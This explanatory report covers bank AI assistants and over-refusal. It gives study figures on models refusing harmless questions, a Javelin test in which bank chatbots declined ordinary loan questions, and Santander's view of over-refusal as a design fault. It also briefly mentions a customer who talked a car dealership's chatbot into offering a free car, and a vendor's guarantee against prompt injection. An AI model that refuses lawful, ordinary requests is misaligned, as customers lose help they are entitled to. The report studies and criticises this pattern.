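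They trained several small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the wording of the safety replies. In the most specific version, the reason named the act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") rather than just referring to "this kind of behavior". The table gives the share of harmless *XSTest* questions and of harmful requests that two of the models answered.

| Safety replies used in training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Mistral 7B: harmless | Mistral 7B: harmful |
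|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reason that names the act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Removing the stock sentence let both models answer far more harmless questions. Even moving it from the start of the reply to the end raised the share that Llama answered from 39% to 60%. These counts are stricter than those in the study of contrastive refinement, because the judge did not count partial refusals or overcautious replies as answers.

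The models also became somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests. Kim and Kim call the safety performance comparable. That is fair for Llama but generous for Mistral, whose rate of answering harmful requests rose from zero to 6% or 8%. On four tests with requests designed to trick the model, the versions trained on reasons alone did no worse than the originals. Average scores on general ability barely changed.

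Most banks buy a finished model, so these methods are mainly for developers and the few firms that train their own. FinRAG-12B, for instance, learned to reply "I don't know" from thousands of examples that used the phrase. A bank's developer could test whether examples that name the missing fact ("These pages don't give the early repayment charge") teach the distinction better, though nobody appears to have tried this. Neither method changes a separate guardrail, and both studies used small models that refused far more than the leading models of 2026 do.

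### Banks that avoid the subject

Many banks' assistants still deflect ordinary questions. *When It Comes to Chatbots, Banks Are Falling Behind Fintechs* (Grant, 2026) describes a test in which analysts at the research firm Javelin asked the chatbots of many of the world's top banks which loans the bank offered, at what rates, who was eligible and how to apply. Some chatbots sent a link, and Javelin's Dylan Lerner said that "in almost every case they couldn't answer any of the questions".

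All of these are requests for information. Providing it needs no licence, and a bank's own website usually has the answers. Lerner thought that banks feared liability, and mentioned a customer who had got a car dealership's chatbot to offer a car for nothing. That risk is a good reason to stop an assistant from agreeing to a loan, but not to stop it from telling customers which types of loan the bank offers.

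Some newer financial firms have built assistants for these questions. The online mortgage lender Better has one that guides customers through a home loan, and Candidly has one that helps employees of its corporate clients choose how to repay student loans. Grant gives no counts, does not name the banks and does not show whether the newer firms' answers were correct. Javelin also sells advice to the industry it criticises. Even so, the test is the most direct published evidence that large banks' assistants refuse questions they could lawfully answer.

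The Spanish bank Santander says in an undated statement that an assistant frustrates customers if it refuses too often and may give unreliable information if it refuses too little. Its head of responsible AI, Luis Ibáñez, says the bank reduces over-refusal by studying the language customers use, the context they give and what they expect. The bank also recommends explaining the reason for a refusal and suggesting alternatives.

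This is sensible and fits the evidence on filters that misclassify fraud reports and dialect. But Santander publishes no refusal rate from before or after the work, and no example of a question its assistant used to refuse and now answers. The statement shows that a large bank regards over-refusal as a design fault, but outsiders can't tell how far the bank has corrected it.

### A guarantee against made-up answers

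Glia, a US company, supplies assistants to more than 700 banks and credit unions. Its contracts now guarantee that customers won't see answers the AI made up and that hidden or hostile instructions will have no effect on the assistant, according to the company's announcement, carried by FF News as *Glia Launches Industry-First Contractual Guarantee Against AI Hallucinations and Prompt Injections* (2026).

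Glia can promise this because its assistant sends answers the bank approved beforehand instead of writing new ones during the conversation. A language model works out what the customer wants, and the system then picks an answer. Staff can read every answer in advance, and a lawyer can check that none of them amounts to regulated advice. When the assistant fails, the bank can find out whether the right answer was missing or the system picked the wrong one.

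A bank that limits its assistant to approved text gives up any answer that nobody wrote in advance. Suppose a customer asks, "I'm two years into a five-year fix. What would it cost to pay off £10,000 now?" An LLM with the mortgage terms and access to the account could work out the charge. Unless the bank has also built a calculator for this, an assistant limited to approved text can only explain early repayment charges in general, which is accurate but doesn't tell the customer the cost. Questions that combine two subjects or mention an unusual circumstance are likely to get even less useful answers.

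Approved text can also mislead if the system misunderstands the question. For example, a customer who asks about a mortgage might be told that there is no early repayment charge, when that is true only of the bank's personal loans. Glia reports an "understanding rate" of more than 92%, so the system might not understand up to 800 of every 10,000 messages. The announcement doesn't define the rate or explain what happens to messages the system doesn't understand. An executive at one client, Heritage Federal Credit Union, said that the system had needed less maintenance than expected, but did not mention refusals. The guarantee covers invented answers, and a bank that buys the system should ask for a separate limit on unanswered questions.

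### Scripted and generative assistants at large banks

Bank of America's Erica, the best-known assistant at a US bank, has long worked in a similar way, matching requests to answers that staff prepared. The generative features the bank added in 2026 went to EricaAssist, its tool for employees. In 2024, Bank of America said that more than 98% of customers got the answers they needed from Erica, in 44 seconds on average. The 98% figure is the bank's own and depends on how it decides what a customer needed.

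Other banks let a model write the replies, as Ryt Bank does within the limits of its assistant's documents and filters. In the UK, NatWest worked with OpenAI on a generative version of its assistant, Cora, and in March 2025 reported a 150% improvement in customer satisfaction and fewer conversations that needed an employee. Fewer handoffs could mean that Cora answered more questions, or that customers found it harder to reach a person. The rise in satisfaction makes the first explanation more likely, but the 150% figure is hard to interpret without a starting score.

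The next step is an assistant that can act as well as answer. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) gives the example of software that moves idle cash into an account with a higher rate. CeFPro Connect's *Banks Face New Risks as Agentic AI Powers Toward 2026 Launch* (2025) reports that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing customer trials for 2026 under FCA oversight. These assistants could freeze a card or open a dispute where older ones could only refuse. They could also make costlier mistakes, so their filters may well be stricter.

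No bank appears to publish a false-refusal rate for its assistant. The figures banks do release cover use, satisfaction or the share of conversations that end without an employee getting involved, and all of these can look good while false refusals are common. Two figures that banks already need to set a threshold would be far more informative: the share of refusals that a reviewer judged wrong, for each type of request, and the share of refused customers who then reached an employee, with the average wait.

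### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Two firms have publicly reversed decisions to rely less on staff. Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna compared this to the work of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always speak to a person.

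Klarna kept its assistant, and by late 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 employees. But the company no longer assumed that automating a high share of chats makes human staff dispensable. Customers whom an assistant can't help still need a person, and their problems are usually harder. Klarna hasn't published how many of these customers received a false refusal.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice assistant, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, kept the jobs and admitted that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business needs.

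In the Australian case, the bank planned its staffing around the calls it expected the assistant to remove. If an assistant removes fewer calls than forecast, every customer it hands to staff waits longer, and a refusal threshold that assumed quick handoffs is no longer justified. The episode doesn't show whether the assistant refused too much, since calls can rise for many other reasons. A bank can avoid this mistake by running the assistant for several months and measuring the remaining calls before deciding how many staff it needs.

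### Customers' own AI agents

In autumn 2026 several large US banks also began to refuse requests from AI agents that act for customers. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America limited what outside agents can do in an account (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Citigroup still lets customers share read-only data with some providers. Bank of America said it would keep its limits until it had worked out who is liable for payments an agent authorises. Some customers had given agents their passwords. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (Dunya News, 2026) cites a person in the industry who said the resulting transactions can't count as unauthorised. The customer could then lose Regulation E's caps on losses.

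Critics see other motives for the restrictions. Agents could automatically move deposits that now earn nothing, and an economist at the investment firm Apollo estimated that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would pay $47 billion a year more if they had to offer 3% on that money. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) argues that customers who let agents in may now bear the losses. According to Albu, regulators had privately welcomed the restrictions. But *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by December they were examining whether the banks' liability policies were unfair.
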